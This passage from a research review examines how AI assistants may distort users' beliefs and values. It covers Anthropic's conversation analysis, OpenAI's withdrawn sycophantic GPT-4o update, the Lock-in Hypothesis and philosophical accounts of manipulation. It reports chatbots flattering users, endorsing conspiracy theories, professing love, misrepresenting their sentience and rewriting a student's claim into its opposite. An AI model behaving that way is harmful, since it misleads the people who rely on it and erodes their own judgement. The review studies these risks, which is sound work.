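The researchers could rarely tell from transcripts whether any of this happened, so they mostly measured the potential for it. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about the illness. That control creates a potential for harm even if the doctor always acts in the patient's interest. For value judgements, the potential is high when a user keeps asking the assistant what is right and treats its answers as authoritative.

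### How often, and about what

The table combines figures from the paper and Anthropic's summary of it. The last column counts conversations with signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

| Risk | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
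| Value judgements handed to the assistant | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions out of line with the user's values | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Each kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Even so, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Mild cases are far more common but can be trivial, such as the instructions' example of a user who asks eight times whether to buy a Honda or a Toyota.

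The risks were concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, as did about 5% of those about health and about society and culture. The figure for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations, was below 1%. The potential for harm was also higher when users seemed vulnerable, for instance because of a bereavement or a mental health crisis. People in a crisis may ask for more direction, so this doesn't show that Claude singled them out, as the chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues did with gullible simulated users.

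About a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs contained signs that the user's beliefs had been distorted. Some users ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. About 2% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort actions contained signs that the user's actions had been distorted. Typically, users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, then came back and said things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret following advice never return to say so. But some of those who acted on a conspiracy theory may have believed it before they talked to Claude.

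*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the chat logs of people who said that a chatbot had harmed them. In every case, the chatbot had professed romantic love or close friendship and had misrepresented its sentience or abilities. Such logs give a closer view of how conversations go wrong, but they cannot be used to estimate how often this happens, because the sample includes only people who reported harm.

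### What a transcript leaves out

Sharma and colleagues found no case in which Claude had clearly distorted someone's value judgements. This is weak evidence that it never happened, because they could detect a case only if the user recognized the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. Someone whose values had changed completely would see no problem to mention, as with Alice and her diet.

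A transcript also doesn't record what the user valued before the conversation. Suppose a woman ends a conversation convinced that her career matters more than her relationship. She may have adopted the assistant's priorities or finally put her own into words. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which covers another million conversations, acknowledges that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

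The instructions for rating value judgements exclude cases where the assistant agrees with a judgement the user has already made, although this kind of influence matters a great deal for assistants trained on approval. For example, if a user expresses contempt for a colleague and Claude merely agrees, this does not count. The exclusion makes sense for identifying people who hand their judgements over to Claude. But if years of agreement made someone more contemptuous of other people, this measure would not detect it.

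In the records, some people readily ask Claude for verdicts, such as whether they were wrong, whether a partner is manipulative or what they should do, and they rarely dispute the answer. Anthropic concludes that these users give up their judgement voluntarily and that Claude goes along with it. An assistant could therefore shape many people's value judgements just by answering their questions, without trying to persuade anyone.

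### Users approve of risky conversations

To find out how users felt about such conversations, the researchers used the same method on more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. About 80% of all ratings were positive. For each of the three risks, the share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Training an assistant on these ratings could therefore reward it for conversations that put people's judgement at risk.

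This evidence has several gaps. Most users never rate anything, and those who do may be unusual. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user may have liked something other than the part Opus flagged. The records also can't show how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. The controlled trials of sycophancy fill this last gap, since participants rated flattering replies more highly than critical ones.

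Approval was below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted value judgements that were not their own. Anthropic presents this as a gap between how people see these conversations at the time and how they see them later. But it identified these cases partly by expressions of regret, and people who express regret are less likely to give a thumbs-up. Approval was above average where users had adopted false beliefs. Most of these users still held the beliefs, so they had no reason to think anything had gone wrong.

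### A rise with several possible causes

In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential for harm became more common over the year, especially after May 2025. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But it continued for months, and a change caused only by the new models should have been more sudden.

People were also discussing personal topics more often, but this could explain only part of the increase, because the rates rose within those topics too. Sharma and colleagues leave several other possibilities open. Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude or asking it for advice, or more vulnerable people may have started giving feedback.

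Part of the rise could even be an illusion caused by better models. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations are risky and 500 are complaints about faulty code. If the code improves and the complaints stop, the risky share rises from 5% to 10%, although the number of risky conversations stays the same.

Anthropic also reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of Claude to the next, so a more flattering model is not an obvious explanation. Its later analysis, of conversations from March and April 2026, found that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back. Anthropic used these patterns to create new training data, and in tests on relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as the previous version.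 Other changes between the two versions may account for some of that improvement.

### What the preference model rewards

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 invented conversations, each ending with a message that invited a harmful reply, such as a request that Claude confirm a delusion or make a decision for the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each. The researchers checked whether picking the replies with the highest scores from the preference model made harmful replies more or less common.

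It made little difference. The preference model did not favour harmful replies as strongly as the users' ratings might suggest, but it did not reliably discourage them.

One example shows how mild a "harmful" reply could be. A user with a report due hasn't eaten by 1 p.m., can't think straight and asks Claude to "just decide for me". One reply orders the user to stop, eat and then work for 45 minutes. The other also suggests eating first, but asks what sounds more doable. The first scored 0.838 and the second −0.139. By the usual formula, a rater would prefer the first about 73% of the time, and it is hard to call that preference wrong. Sharma and colleagues admit that the model they used to judge the replies sometimes treated identical advice differently only because one version included a phrase like "you know best". They also acknowledge that users' approval may reflect a robust human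 desire to defer.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, a change in how OpenAI trained GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made the assistant noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on 24 and 25 April. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

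OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also suspects that letting the model remember past conversations worsened sycophancy in some cases. It called this an early assessment and gave no figures, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

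The checks before release failed partly because they also relied on approval. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company released the model because of the positive signals from users. It has since promised to add such tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release.

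The GPT‑4o update is the clearest real case of the mechanism that Williams and colleagues simulated, in which rewarding approval makes an assistant worse for its users. However, it is evidence only about the assistant, not about whether its users changed. In a shorter statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. As with feeds, though, giving more weight to long-term satisfaction could also reward lasting changes in what satisfies people.

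### How much of the flattery comes from approval

Two later studies suggest that human approval only partly explains sycophancy. One of them, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), examined three large collections of human judgements comparing chatbot answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and much of this preference arose where the user was right.

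On Chatbot Arena, a public site where people put their own questions to two models and vote for the better answer, users preferred the more agreeable answers by 23.4 points when they had made an unjustified claim about morals or relationships. Raters whom researchers recruited in five countries to capture diverse values slightly preferred the less agreeable answers, by 2.3 points. People may be more tempted by agreement when the question is their own, as it is for users who give a thumbs-up in ChatGPT or Claude.

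In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models. Before preference training, when the models had only learned to predict text and imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores afterwards. Preference training raised the scores in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Approval could still have had an indirect influence, because developers often take example answers from existing models, which may have learned to please raters.

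A model can learn to flatter people by imitating agreeable writing, even if it is never rewarded for flattery. Training it on better examples might largely fix this, but if developers then reward it for users' approval, as OpenAI did, it can learn to flatter again.

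## Models of value change across a population

Small changes in individual users can shift a whole society's values only if they point in roughly the same direction and last long enough to add up.

### How small shifts add up

Suppose using an assistant shifts a person's values by d each month, and a fraction r of her accumulated shift survives to the next month. She has moved by d after one month, d + rd after two, and d + rd + r²d after three. If r is below 1, the total shift approaches d / (1 − r). The table assumes d is 0.1 standard deviations. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured d or r for values.

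| Fraction that survives each month (r) | Total shift, in standard deviations | Months to get at least halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 14 |
| 1 | No limit | – |

If she starts in the middle of the population, a shift of 0.2 takes her to about the 58th percentile and a shift of 2 to about the 98th. Researchers running a month-long experiment would measure the same 0.1 in both cases, so they could not distinguish the small influence from the large one.

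The best available figure for persistence comes from the debating and canvassing experiments, in which about 14% of the AI's effect on political opinions remained after roughly ten months. If the effect faded at a constant rate, 82% of it would remain from one month to the next, and repeated monthly shifts would eventually add up to 5.6 times a single month's shift. But the effects seemed to fade quickly at first and then slowly, and if a tenth of every shift never faded, that part alone would add up to one standard deviation after 100 months.

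An assistant might also draw people towards a particular outlook, closing 5% of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is 2 standard deviations, a user moves by 0.1 in the first month and approaches a total of 2, as she does in the original model when r is 0.95. To distinguish the two models, researchers would have to take the assistant away. Her shift would then fade in the original model, but in this one she would keep the new outlook if nothing pulled her back.

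### Whether the shifts cancel out

Now suppose a million people each move by 2 standard deviations, with each person's direction decided by a separate fair coin toss. The population's average would typically move by only 2/√1,000,000, or 0.002 standard deviations. The society would still change, because people would end up much further apart. If 55% moved one way and 45% the other, the average would move by 0.2 standard deviations.

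A single assistant that talks to hundreds of millions of people could easily push them all in the same direction. X's algorithm moved its new users to the right on average, and in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, three companies' chatbots all moved people towards personal values. Flattery should instead widen differences more than it moves the average, because an assistant that agrees with everyone pushes people further in whatever direction they already lean.

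Shifts in values could also spread to people who never use AI. Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* that one relative who becomes more certain about politics through using AI might lower a whole household's standards for checking claims. They offer this as a conjecture and have no data on how often it happens.

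### Three different outcomes

Discussions of AI and society often treat three outcomes as one, though each needs different evidence. In the table, four people rate a value's importance from 0 to 10.

| Outcome | Before | After | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves the same way | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4, 6, 8, 10 | A change in the average, compared with similar people who did not use the system |
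| Everyone becomes more alike | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4, 5, 5, 6 | A fall in the spread, compared with the same kind of group |
| Change stops | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2, 4, 6, 8, even after events or arguments that would once have changed minds | Measurements over many years, including after such events |

A population's values can shift on average, become more uniform, or stop changing, and each can happen without the others. For example, everyone's values can shift in the same direction while people disagree as much as before, or people can come to share the same values and later change them together. Value lock-in occurs when a whole civilization's values stop changing.

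### The Lock-in Hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to connect these outcomes to AI. Developers train models on what people say and prefer. The models repeat people's beliefs back to them, and users take this as independent confirmation and grow more confident. Developers then train the next models on what these more confident users say. Qiu and colleagues predict that this loop will eventually lead populations to converge on false beliefs and hold them too firmly for new evidence to dislodge.

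The formal model concerns a question with a true answer, such as how much a policy reduces crime. In each round, everyone makes a new, imperfect measurement and consults the same AI, which has combined all their beliefs into one estimate. Each person then averages her own evidence with the AI's estimate, giving more weight to whichever seems more certain. She mistakenly treats the AI as an independent source. Its estimate already includes her earlier belief, so she counts the same evidence twice, and the AI counts it again in the next round.

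Let N be the number of people plus the one AI, λ₁ the trust that the AI places in each person's belief, and λ₂ the trust that each person places in the AI's. A trust of 1 means taking the other's stated certainty at face value, and a trust of 0.1 means discounting it to a tenth. The group fails to reach the truth, with probability 1, when

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

At or below that threshold, it reaches the truth with probability 1.

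The expression on the left is the factor by which confidence grows each time it travels from the people to the AI and back. With 100 people and trust of 0.2 in both directions, that factor is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4. After five round trips, the original confidence has grown about a thousandfold, while each new measurement has added the same small amount. The errors in the first few measurements therefore dominate, and later evidence has little effect.

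How easy the condition is to meet depends on how trust changes with the size of the group. A group of 100 people needs trust of only slightly more than 0.1 in each direction, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each member of a larger group less weight. If the AI divided one person's worth of trust equally among all its users, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the condition would reduce to λ₂ > 1, meaning that people would have to trust the AI more than themselves.

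The theorem also does not determine how wrong the final belief is. If many people make independent errors, their early average may be close to the truth, and the group would mainly be overconfident. A shared bias would be more dangerous, but the model does not include one. The model also does not directly cover values, where there may be no true answer. Qiu and colleagues mention racism and slavery as examples of what a population could lock in, but these are analogies and do not follow from the theorem.

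### Societies made of language models

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-Nano. Each copy held an opinion taken from a Reddit debating forum, for example on whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round, the copies consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which could see the group's opinions. On all four topics, the range of opinions shrank and the group ended near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

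This result is less surprising given the instructions, which described the authority as an expert, told it to pick one of the existing opinions, and required the others to take an unambiguous stance without calling the issue complex. The simulation also introduced no new evidence about the topics. It shows that the loop can make instruction-following language models converge, but real people argue back, ask friends and read the news.

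A later simulation gives a more basic reason for doubt. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026), about 1,200 simulated people discussed topics such as the retirement age and automation in shops. Each had the background and values of a real respondent to the World Values Survey, which covers dozens of countries. The researchers placed each person on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from "survival" (an emphasis on security) to self-expression. Each simulated person had about six conversations and kept a summary of them in memory.

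Depending on the model, only 2% to 6% of these simulated people noticeably changed their values over their conversations. But from the start, more than half failed to express the values they were assigned. The table shows how the simulated population as a whole differed from the real one.

| Share of the population | Assigned from the survey | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
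| Moderate on both scales | 19.8% | 13.0% | 7.7% | 6.6% |
| Traditional and survival-oriented | 10.3% | 18.4% | 37.2% | 39.2% |

Few of the simulated people changed their values once they had started talking, so most of the difference between the assigned values and the final ones must come from how the models play their parts. Anyone who compared only those two sets of values might wrongly attribute the moderates' shift towards tradition and security to conversation. Atif and colleagues used another language model to judge the values expressed, so the percentages are rough, but all three models produced fewer moderates than were assigned. A simulated society that ends up at the extremes, as in the experiment by Qiu and colleagues, may therefore reflect the model more than it reflects people.

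Simulated people are also too similar to one another. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, gave three models the backgrounds of participants in a writing experiment and asked them to invent metaphors, as the participants had. Every simulated group was less varied than every human group, and the best reached only 75% of the diversity of people writing without AI. Writing in the participants' native languages narrowed the gap but did not close it. Simulations that start with too little variety are a poor way to estimate how quickly a real population loses it.

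### What real conversations show

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from people in WildChat, a public collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over a year. They used language models to extract the concepts in each conversation and pick out the 2.5% most related to morality, politics or religion. They arranged all the concepts in a tree, with related ones on nearby branches, and measured how widely users' messages ranged across it.

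Over the year, the diversity of value-related concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. The results around model updates were more consistent. The slope of the diversity trend decreased on each of the three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of diversity suggested a decline after updates, but the results were statistically significant for only two, which did not include the main measure (p = 0.07).

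Looking for a bend at a particular date rules out causes that change gradually, such as a slow change in who uses the website. It does not isolate the feedback loop, because an update changes many things at once. A new version may be better at some tasks, refuse different requests or write in a different style. Any of these could change what people ask about and produce the same decline, even if developers had never trained the new version on users' beliefs. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they are not certain why the drops occurred.

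The measure also records what people talk about rather than what they believe, so someone who stops asking about religion and asks only about politics lowers the diversity score even if her values haven't changed. To test the loop, a company could train two otherwise identical versions of a model, one with recent user conversations in its training data and one without. It could then randomly assign people to each version and survey their beliefs over several rounds of retraining.

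### Is AI making people's work more alike?

Researchers have better evidence on whether AI makes writing more alike. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) reports an early experiment in which people wrote argumentative essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback. InstructGPT made different people's essays more similar, but GPT-3 did not. The similarity came from the sentences that InstructGPT supplied. The parts that people wrote themselves were no less varied, so there was no sign that the writers themselves had become more alike.

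In Dong and Yakura's experiment, the variety of people's metaphors depended on what they used the AI for. Some participants wrote metaphors without AI, some received ideas from it, and some thought of their own metaphor and then had the AI help explain it. The table shows the average similarity of the metaphors in each group, with higher scores meaning less variety.

| | No AI | AI supplies the idea | AI helps explain the writer's idea |
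|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

When the AI supplied the ideas, both groups became less varied, and the non-native speakers' extra variety was no longer detectable. When it only helped people explain their own ideas, the metaphors stayed about as varied as without AI, although the explanations became more alike. Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts, summarized in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), similarly found that style became more uniform while the core content remained the same.

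Editing can change content too. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked three companies' models to revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, using an expert's feedback. The students' own revisions had been small and had gone in different directions, while all three models made larger changes that pushed the essays in a common direction. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, reversed the claim, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

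The same paper reports that people who relied heavily on AI wrote nearly 70% more essays that took no side on whether money leads to happiness. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned access to the AI but not how much people used it. Of the 55 people with access, 28 used it little or not at all for writing. People without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let the AI write for them.

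Outside experiments, the evidence for convergence is less reliable. Researchers often use software to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure how similar the lists are. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) shows that some versions of this method mostly detect text length. Liu's earlier study of two political forums on Reddit had suggested that conservatives' comments became more alike after ChatGPT appeared. But those comments had been getting shorter until 2022, which made them look increasingly varied, and the apparent change came when they stopped shrinking. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, they still got 81% of the original result. When they used a measure that accounted for length, the effect disappeared.

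They found the reverse on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. Answers on two large technical sites seemed to become more alike after ChatGPT's release, but only because they had become longer. Left- and right-wing users on the Reddit forums did become more alike, but this happened between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

These results don't overturn the experiments. Liu and Shu re-analysed 293 stories from a well-known experiment by Doshi and Hauser and still found that stories were more alike when their writers had received an AI's idea. In an experiment, researchers can ensure that a whole group gets AI ideas, whereas on a forum many people may still write without AI. Liu and Shu also reviewed 31 studies of homogenization, and most of those at risk from the length problem tracked texts over time or used older kinds of embedding.

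*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found that people have used words typical of AI moderately more often in unscripted conversation since 2022. Many of these words were already becoming more popular, so AI may have amplified the trend or only picked it up. Training on approval may partly explain the models' vocabulary. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites research that traces the overused words to learning from human feedback, an explanation that also fits the difference between InstructGPT and GPT-3.

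None of these studies measured values, and two people can express opposite convictions in the same style. Shared wording could still make people's values more alike, since their opinions tend to shift toward what they write with an AI's help, but nobody has shown that this happens.

### Why a shared model need not erase differences

A feedback loop can narrow the differences between people without eliminating them. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which each writer has a preferred style and settles somewhere between it and the AI's. Suppose one writer would naturally use informal phrasing in 20% of sentences and another in 60%, while the AI uses it in 80%. If both settle halfway between their own style and the AI's, they end up at 50% and 70%, and the gap between them shrinks from 40 percentage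 points to 20.

If developers keep retraining the AI on what the two writers produce, the AI's share of informal phrasing falls to 40%, and the writers settle at 30% and 50%. Retraining has changed the common style, but the gap between the writers is still 20 points. It shrinks further only if they give the AI more weight or their own preferences change.

This model reaches a different conclusion from Qiu and colleagues' Lock-in Hypothesis because the writers it simulates have fixed preferences that keep pulling them apart. In Qiu and colleagues' model, recycled confidence eventually outweighs everyone's own evidence. How far a real population would converge therefore depends on whether people keep some source of judgement that AI doesn't influence. Thejaswi and colleagues also find that differences can survive if each person's AI learns mainly from that person.

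People may still conform more than is good for the group. Each writer benefits from clear, polished prose, while everyone shares the loss of variety. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, ideas from AI similarly raised the ratings of individual metaphors but made the whole collection less varied.

### Personal assistants and slower change

Personal assistants might preserve differences between people but slow change. Tomašev and colleagues model a population in which each person has an assistant that keeps a record of her values. The assistant updates this record gradually and, by acting on it, pulls her back towards her past values. Other people also influence her, and experience pulls her towards whatever values best suit current conditions, which keep changing.

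Leaving out other people and random fluctuations, the equations imply that her values end up behind conditions by

(v / w) × (1 + a / u),

where v is how fast conditions change, w how quickly she learns from experience, a how strongly the assistant pulls her back and u how quickly it updates its record. Take v = 0.01 and w = 0.1 as an illustration. Without an assistant, she is 0.1 behind. With an assistant that pulls as strongly as experience does (a = 0.1) and updates quickly (u = 0.5), she is 0.12 behind. If it updates slowly (u = 0.01), she is 1.1 behind.

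Tomašev and colleagues call this kind of failure to adapt "value lock-in", but it is much milder than values being unable to change. In the example, her values still change as fast as conditions do, but with a delay. Even if the assistant never updated its record, her values would keep changing at half that speed, though they would fall further behind over time.

Someone who falls behind together with her assistant may not notice, because people in the model use an assistant more when it matches their current values, whether or not those values suit the world. She therefore keeps trusting it, which Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. They recommend assistants that adapt as people and conditions change.

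The model assumes that each set of conditions has a set of values that suits it best. If hard times rewarded cruelty, a person whose assistant kept her kind would count as poorly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues say they are not making an ethical claim and that resisting social change can be a moral duty. Whether slower change is harmful therefore depends on where a society would otherwise be heading. Studies that check only whether people's values are becoming more similar would miss this slowing, since people with such assistants could remain as different from one another as before.

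## When a change in one person's values is illegitimate

A change in someone's values can wrong her even if it doesn't spread to anyone else. Asking her if she approves of the change is not a reliable way to tell whether she was wronged, because her answer afterwards may only reflect the influence, as with Alice, and asking her beforehand has other problems.

### Why approval settles so little

Governments face this problem when they nudge people, which means presenting a choice so that most will pick a particular option, while leaving the other options available. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the idea, proposed that a nudge is acceptable if the people nudged would later judge that it made them better off. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021), describes a nudge that passes this test but shouldn't. He imagines that he is set against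 having children and his government wears him down with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail until he adopts. He comes to love the child so much that when officials reveal what they did, he is glad they did it. But he would have loved the child however they had persuaded him, so his gratitude is no evidence that their methods were acceptable.

With some choices, people would be happy whichever option they took. Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that in these cases, people's later approval doesn't show which option was better.

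Asking Pettigrew beforehand would have protected him, but always requiring this would rule out much of what people learn from experience. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone what she could not have learned without it, or if it substantially revises her core preferences (definitions quoted in Friedman 2015, *Epistemically Transformative Experience*). Her main example is parenthood, which often does both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* also lists religious conversion, bereavement, and gaining or losing a sense. In *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, Sebo and Paul (2021) argue that people cannot fully anticipate how such experiences will change what they care about, which limits their ability to make informed and authentic plans.

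Some philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little people can know in advance. Elizabeth Harman points out that helping to raise a much younger sibling gives someone some idea of parenthood. People can also ask those who have been through the experience, but Sarah Moss warns that statistics about other people are a poor guide for anyone who can't rule out being an exception. If 90% of long-term users say that an AI companion has been good for them, a new user would need to know, before relying on that figure, that she resembles them and that the companion hasn't simply changed their standards.

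A change in someone's values can be illegitimate even if they approve of it both before and after. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) describes someone who values both a childless life and parenthood highly, but slightly prefers parenthood. Becoming a parent would make him value parenthood much less, and a childless life even less. He would approve of the choice both before and after, although he would have been better off without children. An AI assistant could win a user's approval in the same way by making everything else in her life seem dull.

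### Being able to steer

Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem* (2023), a series of posts on AI alignment, looks at how a change in values happens rather than who approves of it. Ammann compares two people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to more concerts. Eventually he loves the music as much as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and makes its members love it by using drugs and coercive psychological techniques.

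Daniel and Elsa end up with the same new taste, but only Elsa's change seems wrong. Ammann attributes this mainly to how far each of them directed the process and could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any point. Elsa may have chosen to attend her first meetings, but the cult's methods then undermined her ability to choose.

Daniel's case also shows how a person can direct a change in their values without approving of the result in advance. *1. Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard, who argues that people can rationally pursue a value they only dimly grasp. Daniel cannot yet say what is good about jazz, but he has his own reasons to keep listening.

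Ammann also considers a harder case, in which Finley has no particular interest in jazz until a recommender system shows them a stream of videos about it. A few weeks later they are obsessed. Finley never set out to change, and the company designed the system for profit, possibly in ways that encourage compulsive viewing. But nobody coerced Finley, who could have stopped watching. Ammann concludes that the case is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. She presents her account as a starting point and plans to test it on parenting and education. These pose an obvious difficulty for the account, since young children direct very little of their own upbringing.

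### Two opposite risks

On this account, AI systems can do wrong by causing illegitimate changes in values or preventing legitimate ones. As an example of the first, Ammann imagines an assistant that has to guess what its user wants to eat. It could guess right more often by narrowing her tastes until she always asks for a burger and fries. One reader replied that recommenders do not generally make people more predictable, since clickbait can get a click now and leave the user harder to predict later. That is a good objection to the mechanism, but the assistant could wrong its user by changing her tastes whether the change made her more or less predictable.

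Ammann adapts the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse to explain how a system might prevent legitimate change. What people value guides what they notice. When they adopt a precise measure of a value, such as school grades, they pay more attention to what it covers and less to everything else. A teacher who watches only grades may stop noticing curiosity, and so never discover that the grades leave it out. Similarly, when software screens job applicants by fixed criteria, a recruiter loses the chance to meet an unusual candidate and realize that the firm should have been looking for something else.

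A designer can avoid illegitimate change by freezing a user's preferences, but this reward lock-in can also prevent legitimate change. Tomašev and colleagues cite Paul's work as a reason not to anchor people to their current values, since this could keep them from having transformative experiences.

Some people deny that fundamental values can ever change legitimately. One of Ammann's readers argued that people should never want their ultimate values to change, only their views about how to serve those values. Someone who loses interest in a yellow box after learning that it contains no chocolates still values chocolate, and perhaps Daniel has likewise only discovered a new source of pleasure. Ammann replies that people meet situations they had never imagined, and could not already have held values about all of them. Pettigrew similarly argues that it is hard to name an unchanging preference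 that would make someone want to avoid having a child before they have one, but want to be a parent afterwards.

### Changes with no way back

Other readers accepted that values change but doubted that people must be able to correct the process. One compared some changes to crossing a rope bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. If a person wants to cross, and would still want to after learning more and thinking carefully, the lack of a way back seems harmless. Ammann takes this objection seriously, but doubts that careful thought would lead each person to a single answer, or that anyone could know in practice what that answer would be. She accepts that her standard would forbid even pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful, unless the button somehow worked through a process that was legitimate for everyone involved.

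Her caution is reasonable when an AI company claims to know what a user would want on reflection. It is less convincing when the user herself chooses a change she cannot reverse, as people do when they have children. A reasonable amendment would be to let people give up the ability to turn back, provided they know they are doing so and nobody has pressured them.

Even that would not cover a series of small bargains. Another reader described a peaceful man who is paid a million dollars for each pill he takes that makes him slightly more willing to murder. Each pill also makes him mind the next one a little less. He could sign a contract beforehand limiting how many he may take, but his later self might object to it. Pettigrew calls a milder version the binding problem. Someone who wants five minutes on social media, but knows he will want thirty once he is online, can install an app that logs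 him out. The app reduces his autonomy if autonomy belongs to the person as he is at each moment, but it may help him live as he wants if autonomy belongs to the whole person over time.

Changes can also be too gradual for anyone to use the ability to stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes love as a change in which no single coffee or dinner transforms anyone, but after decades together a couple may have become people they could not have imagined. Most people would not call this illegitimate. But a user who grows attached to an assistant over a thousand pleasant conversations may likewise never reach a point where stopping seems worth considering, so her freedom to stop protects her less than it appears to.

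### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

A different approach is to look for manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four elements in existing definitions of manipulation but does not settle on a single definition.

**Incentive.** A system may have an incentive to influence people but never learn to act on it. A system can also manipulate people without having an incentive to, as when a language model imitates manipulative passages in its training data.

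Carroll and colleagues say a system has **intent** when we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective. They make no claim about whether it has a mind. One possible test is to change the effects of the system's actions and see whether it adapts to keep its influence. If an assistant switched to inducing guilt when flattery stopped working, that would suggest its influence was systematic rather than accidental.

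Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires that the person be unaware of some aspect of the influence, because someone who knows about it and agrees has been persuaded, and someone who knows but doesn't agree has been coerced. It is unclear which aspect must be hidden. Most people know that an algorithm orders their feed but not how, and even its designers may not understand its strategy. Asking people whether a system has secretly influenced them is unreliable, partly because the question encourages them to say yes.

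**Harm.** Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, mostly because people don't bother to opt out. Some see this as harmless or even beneficial manipulation, while others think bypassing people's judgement is itself a harm. Measuring harm also requires deciding which changes are bad, which will be controversial for political views.

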